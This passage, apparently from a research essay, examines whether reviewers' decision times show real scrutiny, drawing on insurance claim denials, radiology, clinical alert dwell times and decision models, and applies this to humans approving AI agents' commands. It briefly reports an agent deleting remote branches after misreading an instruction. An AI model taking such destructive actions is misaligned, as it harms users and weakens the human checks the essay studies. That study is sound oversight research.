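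Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". After patients sued, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), but did not give another figure. It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that policies based on the medical literature let them do so efficiently. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

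Quick approval can be efficient when someone else has already done the checking. If specialists have worked out which diagnoses justify a test, a doctor does not need to work it out again for every claim. Similarly, a manager does not need to repeat an accountant's check before signing an invoice, and a developer does not need to repeat automated tests before approving a change. A short decision time shows only that the last person did little checking, and the earlier work may have been thorough.

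But the earlier work has to cover the errors that the last reviewer is meant to catch. Cigna's list showed which diagnoses normally justify a procedure, but it could not show whether a particular patient was an exception. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. If they were right, spending longer on the same screen would not have helped much, because it lacked the facts that could have changed the decision.

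ProPublica followed one denial through its appeals. A Maryland physician with bone pain had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This one case does not show how often PxDx denials were wrong. Appeals would not show the rate either, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

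The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and the court held that the company could not read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that Cigna's doctors had only pushed a button, and the lawsuit has not yet established how long they spent. The court dismissed the plaintiffs' separate claim for unpaid benefits and found, on the evidence before it, that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

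By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs request class certification by October 29, 2026. The trial date was November 30, 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

### What radiologists can detect in a fifth of a second

Prior knowledge and earlier checking both reduce what a reviewer has to read. Experts can sometimes also detect a problem without examining an item piece by piece. Kundel and Nodine (1975), in *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search*, showed ten radiologists a set of chest X-rays, half of them normal and half abnormal. When each film was visible for only 200 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to search it, the radiologists detected about 70% of the lesions, compared with 97% when they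 had unlimited time.

A fifth of a second was therefore enough to scrutinize most of the abnormal films, so a very short viewing time does not prove that the reviewer evaluated nothing.

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because someone who calls every film abnormal detects every lesion. However, later research suggests that the ability to detect abnormalities at a glance is real. Raat (2021) describes a "gist of abnormality" that expert radiologists can extract from a brief glimpse of at least some medical images, which lets them tell abnormal images from normal ones at better than chance. Gist comes from the image as a whole, and an observer can be fairly sure that something is present without knowing exactly what or where it is. This would give a radiologist good reason to keep looking, but would often not be enough for a diagnosis.

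The experiment does not make a 200-millisecond approval acceptable. The radiologists missed about 30% of the lesions after a glimpse, compared with 3% when they had unlimited time. The 200 milliseconds also covered only the time the film was visible, and the radiologists could keep thinking after it disappeared. An approval log measures the time until the decision, which includes that thinking and the click.

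The result also doesn't carry over easily to text. Radiologists can take in the broad structure of a chest X-ray at once, but a judge has to read an affidavit a few words at a time, and even an expert can't read nine pages in 26 seconds. The same applies to clinicians who close long drug-interaction alerts within a few seconds, unless they already know the alert.

A very short decision time is weaker evidence when the command is short. An experienced developer may recognise a common command as a whole, much as a radiologist recognises a normal chest image, and have good reason to approve it in under a second. But some fast approvals are less careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Recognising a command is also a poor way to judge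 whether it is safe when the danger is in a detail or the context. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and a command to delete branches can look the same whether or not the user wanted them deleted.

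## How long clinicians look at drug-interaction alerts before overriding them

Doctors who prescribe by computer face much the same problem as a developer reviewing a familiar command. They see many warnings and recognise most of them at once, but occasionally they need to notice that one matters for the patient they are treating. Hospitals have logged millions of responses to these warnings, and a few studies have also checked whether the responses were right.

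A drug-interaction alert appears when a doctor orders a medicine that could react badly with another one the patient takes. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe such alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software checked each new order against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 rules. If a rule matched, the alert named the interaction and often recommended a response, such as avoiding the combination. If the interaction was life-threatening, the doctor could not proceed without stopping one of the medicines. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could either cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". Less serious warnings appeared without interrupting the doctor's work.

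An interruptive alert blocks further work until the clinician responds. The clinician can accept the alert, usually by cancelling or changing the order, or override it by approving the order despite the warning.

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, proposed measuring the time from when an interruptive alert appears to when the clinician dismisses it. For this kind of alert, dwell time and decision time are the same. They found 25,965 drug-interaction alerts, covering 777 different interactions, in three years of hospital records. The median dwell time was 8 seconds. Dwell times ranged from 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes), and the longest was presumably due to someone leaving the computer.

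The ten most frequent interactions produced a third of the alerts. Clinicians dismissed these in a median of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for alerts that occurred only once (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*). Resident physicians, who are still in training, kept alerts open longer than other prescribers did. They may have been more careful, or they may have recognized fewer of the alerts.

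### Why the medians are hard to compare

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, found much shorter times at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, where clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. The study covered 1.2 million alerts but excluded drug-interaction alerts, because the system could not time them accurately. Most of the included alerts asked for missing information, such as a patient's weight, or reminded clinicians of something they had not done.

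One of these alerts, "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses", has seven words, which an average reader finishes in under two seconds. Another, which warned that a patient had orders for both an anticoagulant and an epidural, had about 27 words and would take nearly seven seconds. A doctor who closed an alert after three seconds could have read all of the first, but not all of the second unless they already knew the text.

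Inpatient alerts that clinicians could accept without further input stayed open for a median of 2.2 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for those that required a typed answer or a menu choice. Clinicians spent some of the extra five seconds typing or choosing, so the difference does not show that they thought for longer or made better decisions. Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others. Elias and colleagues point out that these alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret and more likely to need a typed response, any of which could explain the difference.

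The shortest times come from outpatient clinics at a hospital in Taipei. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* (2021) analysed 3.2 million alerts there, most of them administrative, and found a median of 1.3 seconds across the 100 most frequent categories.

| Study | Alerts | Setting | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues | Drug interactions | Children's hospital | 8 seconds |
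| Elias and colleagues | Mostly missing information and reminders | Outpatients | 3.6 seconds |
| Elias and colleagues | Mostly missing information and reminders | Inpatients | 2.4 seconds |
| *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* | Mostly administrative | Outpatients | 1.3 seconds |

Clinicians in Taipei and at the children's hospital were answering different messages, and the hospitals measured time differently, so the sixfold difference in the table does not show that the Taipei clinicians were less careful. The Taipei software recorded which window was at the front of the screen and then matched those records to a separate log of alerts. For one of the ten most common categories, the median was 0.027 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to react to a new window. A keypress already under way or an error in matching the two logs might explain that figure.

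The Taipei study found some evidence that clinicians were not reading messages in full. Messages ranged from 4 to 278 words, but longer ones did not stay open significantly longer (p = 0.097). If clinicians had read each message to the end, length should have had a clear effect. At an average reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.3 seconds, and the median message had 15. But clinicians may already have known the most common messages.

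Estimates of how many alerts clinicians ignore depend heavily on the cut-off researchers choose. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, describes a study that assumed physicians had ignored any reminder they closed in under three seconds. By that rule, clinicians at Duke ignored 67% of inpatient alerts. With a two-second cut-off, the figure falls to 26%. Elias and colleagues consider habit a likely explanation for many of the alerts closed in under two seconds.

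### Faster answers, similar accuracy

Baysari and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether frequent alerts make people respond faster, and recorded whether the responses were correct. They recruited 127 university students who had never used prescribing software and had them enter orders for fictional patients in the training version of a commercial hospital system. The students believed they were testing the system's usability, and the researchers told them to work as quickly as possible.

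For the first 60 orders, alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of orders, depending on the group. The share of relevant alerts also varied between groups. A relevant alert was one that identified a real error, such as penicillin prescribed to a patient allergic to it. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of them relevant. The correct response was to cancel the order if the alert was relevant and to override the alert if it wasn't.

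| Share of earlier orders with an alert | Median dwell time | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen many alerts responded about a third faster than those who had seen few, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The relevance of the earlier alerts had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy. Across all responses, dwell time was not associated with being correct (p = 0.9).

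Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students got faster because nobody told them when they were wrong, so they learned that they didn't need to attend to the alerts. The accuracy figures don't fit that explanation well. A student who overrode every alert would have been right half the time, while the group with the shortest dwell times was right 86% of the time. Those students must have evaluated most of the alerts. They may have become faster because they learned where on the screen to find the important information.

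The lack of association between dwell time and accuracy is also less conclusive than it looks, because the analysis pooled relevant and irrelevant alerts. A hurried student who overrides every alert gets the irrelevant ones right and the relevant ones wrong, so short dwell times could go with correct responses to one kind and errors on the other, and pooling would partly hide both effects. The students did do worse on relevant alerts. Their odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times higher when the right response was to override. Analyzing only the relevant alerts would better test dwell time as a proxy for careful review.

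### When overriding is the right decision

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them. Like the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the warnings mattered, and in real prescribing nobody knows in advance which alerts a doctor should override.

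In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers checked the medical records behind 382 alerts for 20 medicines whose alerts physicians often overrode. They judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. By that standard, a physician who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right about the other 354.

Even alerts that software labels severe can be mostly false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Nearly half of all the alerts were for the same combination of two types of anticoagulant, so many prescribers had probably seen that alert before.

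Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides in a system that had already removed many unimportant warnings, taking eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Many of the others exposed patients to a risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The sample came from the heaviest overriders, so the rate among all prescribers may be different.

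They then checked the patients' records for what happened after the appropriate overrides. In 121 cases the prescriber had promised to "monitor as recommended", but only 43 (35.5%) did so. Those overrides were reasonable when the prescriber clicked, provided that the monitoring followed. Dwell time ends at the click, so it cannot measure whether the monitoring took place. It can also miss an alert's benefits. Baysari and colleagues cite an observational study in which some overridden alerts were still useful because they prompted prescribers to discuss the information with patients.

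The appropriateness of overrides is hard to compare between studies. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of interaction overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Raters within the same study agreed closely, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the wide range probably comes from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria. Some researchers assess the content of the alerts instead. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists judged the content of 82.7% of 647 alerts appropriate, though an alert with accurate content can still be irrelevant to a particular patient.

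To find out whether dwell time predicts an appropriate override, researchers would need both the time and a chart review for the same decisions, but studies rarely have both. Elias and colleagues had the times but could not connect them to changes in care. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Three covered whether overrides were appropriate and three covered how long clinicians took to respond to or process alerts, but none covered both.

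One recent study shows that an alert can change decisions even when clinicians close it quickly. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) compared prescriptions for sinusitis before and after a hospital system began displaying an alert. Clinicians acknowledged the alert after a median of 7 seconds, similar to the time for drug-interaction alerts in McDaniel and colleagues' data. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% of patients to 30%. Supportive care for sinusitis, the comparison, did not change significantly, which makes a general improvement in treatment a less likely explanation.

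The person whose time the system records may not be the one who made the decision. *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues, 2011) followed 46 doctors in 14 hospital teams. Senior doctors chose most of the medicines, while junior doctors entered the orders and received the alerts. The junior doctors nearly always ignored the alerts and never mentioned them to the others. According to *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on the study, prescribers read only 17% of the alerts. Even if a junior doctor had spent longer on an alert, it would not have helped much if the senior doctor never heard about the warning.

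### Measuring alert fatigue

Hospitals often describe fast dismissals and high override rates as alert fatigue, but researchers define the term in different ways. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* quotes a definition that describes a mental state caused by too many alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) cites one that describes a physician becoming less responsive to a type of alert after repeated exposure. Ray and colleagues define it as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant. The first definition concerns how a clinician feels, the second requires data over time, and the third requires knowing why the clinician dismissed the alert.

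Measures of alert fatigue are also inconsistent. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined gave an operational definition, a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, although this is a possible cause of fatigue rather than the fatigue itself. The most common measures in the other reviews were the number of alerts and the rates at which clinicians overrode or accepted them.

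When Duke introduced a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, the median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds and stayed there. Clinicians may have stopped considering the warning, or they may have learned which of the listed responses they usually needed. The experiment with students shows that responses can get faster without becoming less accurate.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. Under this definition, a doctor who correctly dismisses useless alerts faster each month is not fatigued. In one earlier study, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest overall override rate. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should affect all types of alert similarly, so clinicians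 may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, showing the severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts. The proposal is still untested, and applying it would be laborious because someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate.

Measuring dwell time takes much less work than reviewing patients' records, so hospitals can use it to decide which alerts need a record review. If clinicians nearly always close a frequent alert in under two seconds, a pharmacist can check a sample of the records. This check is necessary because irrelevant and important alerts can have the same short median dwell time. If the warnings are irrelevant, the hospital can narrow the rule or turn the alert off. Otherwise, clinicians are missing an important warning. Clinicians may also dismiss an alert quickly because it appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences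 of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

A clinician's next action can be more informative about an individual override than how long the alert stayed open. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) tracked 616 alerts that primary care physicians could open when they chose. The physicians opened the patient's record immediately after 34% of these alerts, and after 55% of those that recommended a medication. The record may contain facts missing from the alert that could change the decision, such as a recent test result. But a physician may open the record without reading it, and one who has just seen the patient may not need to look.

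## Why long decision times do not show careful thought

Careful evaluation usually takes time, but a long decision time is much weaker evidence of care than a very short one is of carelessness. Reading an item takes some minimum amount of time, whereas a careless reviewer can leave it open for any length of time. A doctor may keep an alert open for a minute because they are checking it, because they do not understand it or because a colleague has started talking to them, and the log shows 60 seconds in each case.

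Inferring careful thought from a long decision time is a reverse inference, a conclusion about a mental process drawn from a measure that several processes can produce. The term comes from brain imaging. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the example of the amygdala, a brain structure that pictures of fearful faces reliably activate. Learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so a researcher who sees only the activity cannot conclude that the person saw a fearful face. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in a commentary on *Fairness is intuitive*, apply the same logic to decision times. They argue that fast decisions are not necessarily intuitive, even if intuitive decisions are fast. For the same reason, a slow decision is not necessarily a deliberate one.

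Some reverse inferences are still reasonable. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* uses Bayes' theorem to work out how strong one is, and the same formula applies to decision times:

P(careful | slow) = P(slow | careful) · P(careful) / P(slow)

Suppose a reviewer checks 30% of items carefully and takes more than a minute on 80% of those. If the reviewer also takes more than a minute on 40% of the other items, a decision that takes more than a minute has a 46% probability of being careful. If only 10% of the other items take that long, the probability is 77%. How strongly a long decision time indicates care therefore depends heavily on how often reviewers take a long time for other reasons.

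### How difficulty makes careless decisions slow

Difficulty is a common cause of long decision times. The drift diffusion model, a standard mathematical account of choices between two options, shows how difficulty and caution together affect decision time. In the model, a reviewer gathers noisy evidence for approving or rejecting an item and keeps a running total. The total starts at zero and moves towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, with random noise added. The reviewer gives the correct answer if the total reaches +*a* before −*a*, and the wrong answer if it reaches −*a* first.

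The rate *v* is high when the item is easy for that reviewer, either because the error is obvious or because the reviewer is an expert. The boundary *a* is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before answering, so it represents caution. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for accuracy and mean decision time. With one unit of noise and no initial leaning towards either answer, they are

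accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / *v*) · tanh(*av*)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. The formula for time leaves out the time it takes to perceive the item and to make the response, which a review log would include. The table applies the formulas to two invented reviewers, with time in arbitrary units.

| Reviewer | Item | *a* | *v* | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
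|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | Easy | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 98.2% |
| Cautious | Easy | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 99.8% |
| Less cautious | Hard | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 65% |
| Cautious | Hard | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.11 | 71% |

The cautious reviewer takes 0.75 units on the easy item, and the less cautious reviewer takes 0.97 on the hard one. Someone who compared only these times would mistake the slower reviewer for the more careful one, even though that reviewer requires a third less evidence and is wrong 35% of the time.

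When both reviewers judge the same item, the cautious one takes longer and is right more often. On the hard item, though, the cautious reviewer takes more than twice as long and is right only about six percentage points more often.

Accuracy in the model depends only on the product of *a* and *v*, so two reviewers can be equally accurate at very different speeds. A reviewer with *a* = 1 and *v* = 1 and another with *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.5 are both right 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 units of time and the second takes 3.05, four times as long. An expert and a diligent novice might differ in this way.

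For a given level of caution, average decision times are longest when the reviewer learns nothing from the item. As *v* approaches zero, accuracy falls to 50% and the mean time rises to *a*². A user who reads every word of a command without understanding it is in roughly this position, and would appear in a log as one of the slowest reviewers. But people who are making no progress may give up and approve sooner than the model predicts.

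Researchers developed the model mainly for quick single judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. Reviewing a large code change also involves searching, running tests and remembering how the system works, so nobody should expect the model's formulas to predict how long a review takes. But the confusion between caution and difficulty does not depend on the exact formulas. *Cognitive effort and active inference* found a similar problem in a different model, where different combinations of settings produced the same observable behaviour. It suggests that a lot of effort on a hard task can look like a little effort on an easier one.

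### Reversing a result by changing the choices

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how the same confusion had affected research on economic decisions. Dual-process theories, which many psychologists hold, distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. Some researchers had used response times to decide which kind of thinking produced a choice. Krajbich and colleagues argued that the times might only reflect how strongly people preferred one option.

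In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with a stranger. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1 seconds, but this difference is weak evidence that selfishness is intuitive, because people also chose faster when they preferred one option more strongly. In many of the choices, being generous cost the chooser a lot and helped the stranger only a little, and people chose the selfish option 64% of the time. The researchers calculated the strength of each preference from an estimate of how much each person valued the stranger's money. Once the analysis accounted for this strength, selfish and generous choices did not differ significantly in speed (p = 0.38).

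A sample of 25 people could easily miss a small difference. The researchers' second analysis is more persuasive, because they made a difference appear by changing only which choices they counted. They used data from 41 people who had each made 216 choices between $25 immediately and a larger amount later. Overall, people took the immediate money about half the time, and both kinds of choice took about as long. The researchers then dropped the choices in which waiting looked attractive to a typical person. In the remaining 140 choices per person, taking the immediate money was faster than waiting by about a tenth of a second, which was statistically significant. The participants had not become more impulsive, since the researchers had only removed some of their answers.

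Krajbich and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who had found that people who decided faster gave more to a shared fund and interpreted this as evidence that cooperation is intuitive. In the new version, 175 people each decided three times how to divide 40 units between themselves and a fund shared by a group of four. The return from the fund was different each time.

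| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave less than the slower half when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. At the middle return, which Rand and colleagues had used, the difference was not statistically significant. If generosity were simply the intuitive response, the faster half should have given more at every return.

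The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Most requests are safe, so there are many easy approvals and few easy refusals. Refusals could therefore take longer on average even if users were no more careful when they refused, so comparing the average times would not show which decisions involved more scrutiny.

### What a slowdown can show

In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agreed that researchers cannot label an answer intuitive or deliberate from its speed alone, but noted that many dual-process theorists had already rejected this practice, which they call the labelling fallacy. They also argued that response times remain useful when researchers change a problem and measure how the times change.

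In one type of reasoning problem, a statistic conflicts with a stereotype. For example, the problem might give a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse but describe him like a stereotypical doctor. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, 81% of answers to such problems followed the stereotype. Yet people took about five seconds longer to give a stereotypical answer when the statistic contradicted the description than when the two agreed. People who followed the statistic also slowed down. Many people therefore seem to have noticed the conflict even when they gave the stereotypical answer.

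Both sides expect people to slow down when two answers compete, but they disagree about what happens during the extra time. Krajbich and colleagues think a single process of weighing evidence may be enough to explain the slowdown, while Pennycook and colleagues think that noticing the conflict triggers a separate, deliberate process. Pennycook and colleagues cite experiments with less extreme statistics, such as 700 lawyers and 300 engineers instead of 995 and 5. The slowdown shrank for people who followed the stereotype, but people who followed the statistic took just as long. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that more of the people who followed the stereotype failed to notice the weaker conflict, while those who followed the statistic still had to override the same stereotype.

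For reviewing, the method matters more than this dispute, because it compares two versions of the same item. A researcher could show one group of reviewers a deletion command that matches the user's request, and show a second group the same command with a request it does not match. If both groups take the same time and approve the command, the second group probably did not notice the mismatch. If the second group takes longer, that would be good evidence of attention. If they still approve the command, they probably noticed something without acting on it, like the experts in *EduPanel* who disagreed with wrong ratings but seldom changed their own.

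### Why some errors are fast and others slow

In the simplest drift diffusion model, right and wrong answers take the same time on average for a given item and level of caution, whereas wrong answers should usually be faster if long times indicated careful thought. A longer time in this model therefore does not help predict whether the answer was right.

When items vary in difficulty, errors can take longer on average than correct answers. Suppose the less cautious reviewer in the earlier table judges equal numbers of easy and hard items. Most errors will be on the hard items, which take longer. Errors will therefore take an average of 0.95 units and correct answers 0.68, even though right and wrong answers to any one item take equally long. This reviewer's slower decisions are more likely to be wrong.

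Errors can also be faster than correct answers, for instance when a reviewer expects to approve and starts closer to the approval boundary. Suppose *a* and *v* are both 1 and the reviewer starts halfway towards approval. On a dangerous item, refusals take an average of 0.99 time units and mistaken approvals take 0.42. Correct approvals of equally clear safe items also take an average of 0.42, so the speed of an approval would not indicate whether it was a mistake.

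The drift diffusion model can therefore fit both fast and slow errors after the fact. In *Errors, Fast and Slow*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024) wanted to predict, before collecting any data, which would occur. They assume that two processes compete to determine each answer: an intuitive one that is faster and more consistent, and a deliberate one that is slower but favours the correct answer. If intuition favours the wrong answer, the two processes conflict, and errors should be faster than correct answers because most of them come from intuition. If intuition favours the correct answer, errors should be slower because more of them come from deliberation.

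A reviewer's intuitive response to a permission prompt might be to approve it out of habit. Suppose a reviewer answers half of the prompts by habit, taking one second each and approving 90% of them. The reviewer deliberates over the rest, taking three seconds each and deciding correctly 80% of the time.

| Request | Share answered wrongly | Mean time when right | Mean time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
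| Safe | 15% | 1.9 seconds (approved) | 2.3 seconds (refused) |
| Dangerous | 55% | 2.8 seconds (refused) | 1.4 seconds (approved) |

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested their predictions on 20 datasets from 31 experiments, all collected for other purposes. The tasks included naming the colour of a printed word, recognising words from a list and solving logic problems. When intuition and the correct answer conflicted, errors were significantly faster than correct answers in 23 of the 31 experiments. When the two agreed, errors were significantly slower in 26 (both at the 5% level).

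This strongly supports the pattern, although it does not prove that people have two separate processes. Making the predictions also requires knowing which answer intuition favours. That is clear when a person has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, but less clear when a developer sees an unfamiliar command, which may prompt an immediate refusal instead of a habitual approval.

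The explanation suggests what to look for in Anthropic's planted-command experiment. If testers approved dangerous commands out of habit, they should have decided faster on average than those who refused. If they examined the commands but could not tell that they were dangerous, their approvals could have been as slow as the refusals or slower. Decision times would therefore help to distinguish inattentive reviewers from those who lack the knowledge to judge the command. Slowing reviewers down might help the inattentive ones, but it would do little for those who cannot recognise the danger.

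### Correct answers that need little thought

Treating long decision times as a sign of quality also assumes that good answers require slow thinking. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues against a common form of this assumption, which he calls exclusivity. This is the idea that when intuition suggests a wrong answer, people can reach the right one only by deliberating.

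The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people answer the same problem twice. They first give the answer that comes to mind, usually under time pressure, while memorising something unrelated, or both. They then see the problem again with no time limit. De Neys reports that people who ended up with the right answer often had it from the beginning. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* found the same in tasks that require people to ignore a distracting word or symbol. If correct answers required deliberation, these people should usually have started with the wrong answer.

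Deliberation still helps somewhat. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which restricting people's ability to deliberate reduced their accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from about 62% to 52%. As De Neys acknowledges, nobody can be sure that people did no deliberating before their first answers, because no number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation. A company that counted every approval above some number of seconds as "deliberate" would have the same difficulty.

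*Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people who took longer did better. It timed 391 students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Students who took longer got slightly more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores.

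| Problem | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35.0 seconds | 19.4 seconds | 27.3 seconds |
| Machines | 28.8 seconds | 24.3 seconds | 34.3 seconds |
| Lily pads | 28.2 seconds | 25.0 seconds | 50.6 seconds |

On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers took much longer than the tempting wrong answer, as we would expect if longer times showed more careful thought. On the other two problems, the difference was not statistically significant. The slowest answers to the lily-pad problem were wrong answers that few people would give on instinct. Stupple and colleagues call people who give such answers "cognitive wastrels", because they work hard on a method that cannot succeed.

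Stupple and colleagues suggest several reasons why time and accuracy are only weakly related. Some people try hard but lack the mathematical skill, while others are skilled enough to be both quick and right. People may also spend time justifying the wrong answer they first thought of. This is a particular problem for reviewing, because a reviewer who wants to finish may spend a minute constructing a justification for approval. That minute would not count as scrutiny, as defined here, if it could not have ended in a rejection.

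### When a long time is informative

Many long decision times have nothing to do with evaluation. A reviewer may be away from the desk, answering a message, waiting for a page to load or reading in a second language. Removing idle periods from the log excludes some of this time, but not the time a reviewer spends confused, because a confused reviewer may scroll and click continuously.

Differences in decision time between reviewers are also hard to interpret. *On the Need to Improve the Way Individual Differences in Cognitive Function* uses a study of ageing and word processing to show how reaction times can mislead researchers about how people process information. One person may take longer than another because they require more evidence, extract it more slowly or take longer to move the mouse. Ranking reviewers by average time mixes these causes together and penalises experts for deciding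 quickly.

A long decision time is most informative when the item's difficulty is known and the reviewer is compared with their own usual speed. Suppose reviewers typically spend 40 seconds on an item, and one reviewer usually takes 70% as long as their colleagues, so their expected time is 28 seconds. If they spend 84 seconds, three times as long as expected, neither the item's usual difficulty nor the reviewer's usual speed explains it. The reviewer may have been unusually careful or noticed something odd, provided the log shows that they were not interrupted.

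An experiment in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* shows why it is useful to compare people with themselves. Participants gave a first answer to each problem, rated how right it felt and could then reconsider it. The same people spent an average of 18.8 seconds reconsidering when they changed their answer and 12.2 seconds when they kept it. They also spent longer when their first answer had felt less right. The extra time is at least linked to a process that could change the decision, as scrutiny requires. But people may have changed their answers mostly on harder problems, so difficulty could still explain part of the gap. Changing an answer also does not necessarily improve it.

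Even when an organisation accounts for difficulty and personal speed, one long decision is weak evidence of caution, because decision times vary a great deal by chance. In the drift diffusion model, the less cautious reviewer takes 0.97 units on average to decide the hard item, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so some of that reviewer's decisions will take longer than the cautious reviewer's average of 2.11. The organisation would need to average decision times over many comparable items before concluding that a reviewer had become more or less careful.

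Comparable items are easier to find in some kinds of review than in others. A hospital shows the same drug-interaction alert to hundreds of clinicians, so it can estimate how long that alert usually takes. A code change often has only one or two reviewers, which leaves little or nothing to compare their times with. A team could estimate the change's difficulty from its length and complexity, but those measures can miss other things that make it hard to judge, such as an unfamiliar part of the system. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error in an item, giving that item to many reviewers, and recording how long each one takes and whether they reject it.

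## How accuracy changes with time in inspection tasks

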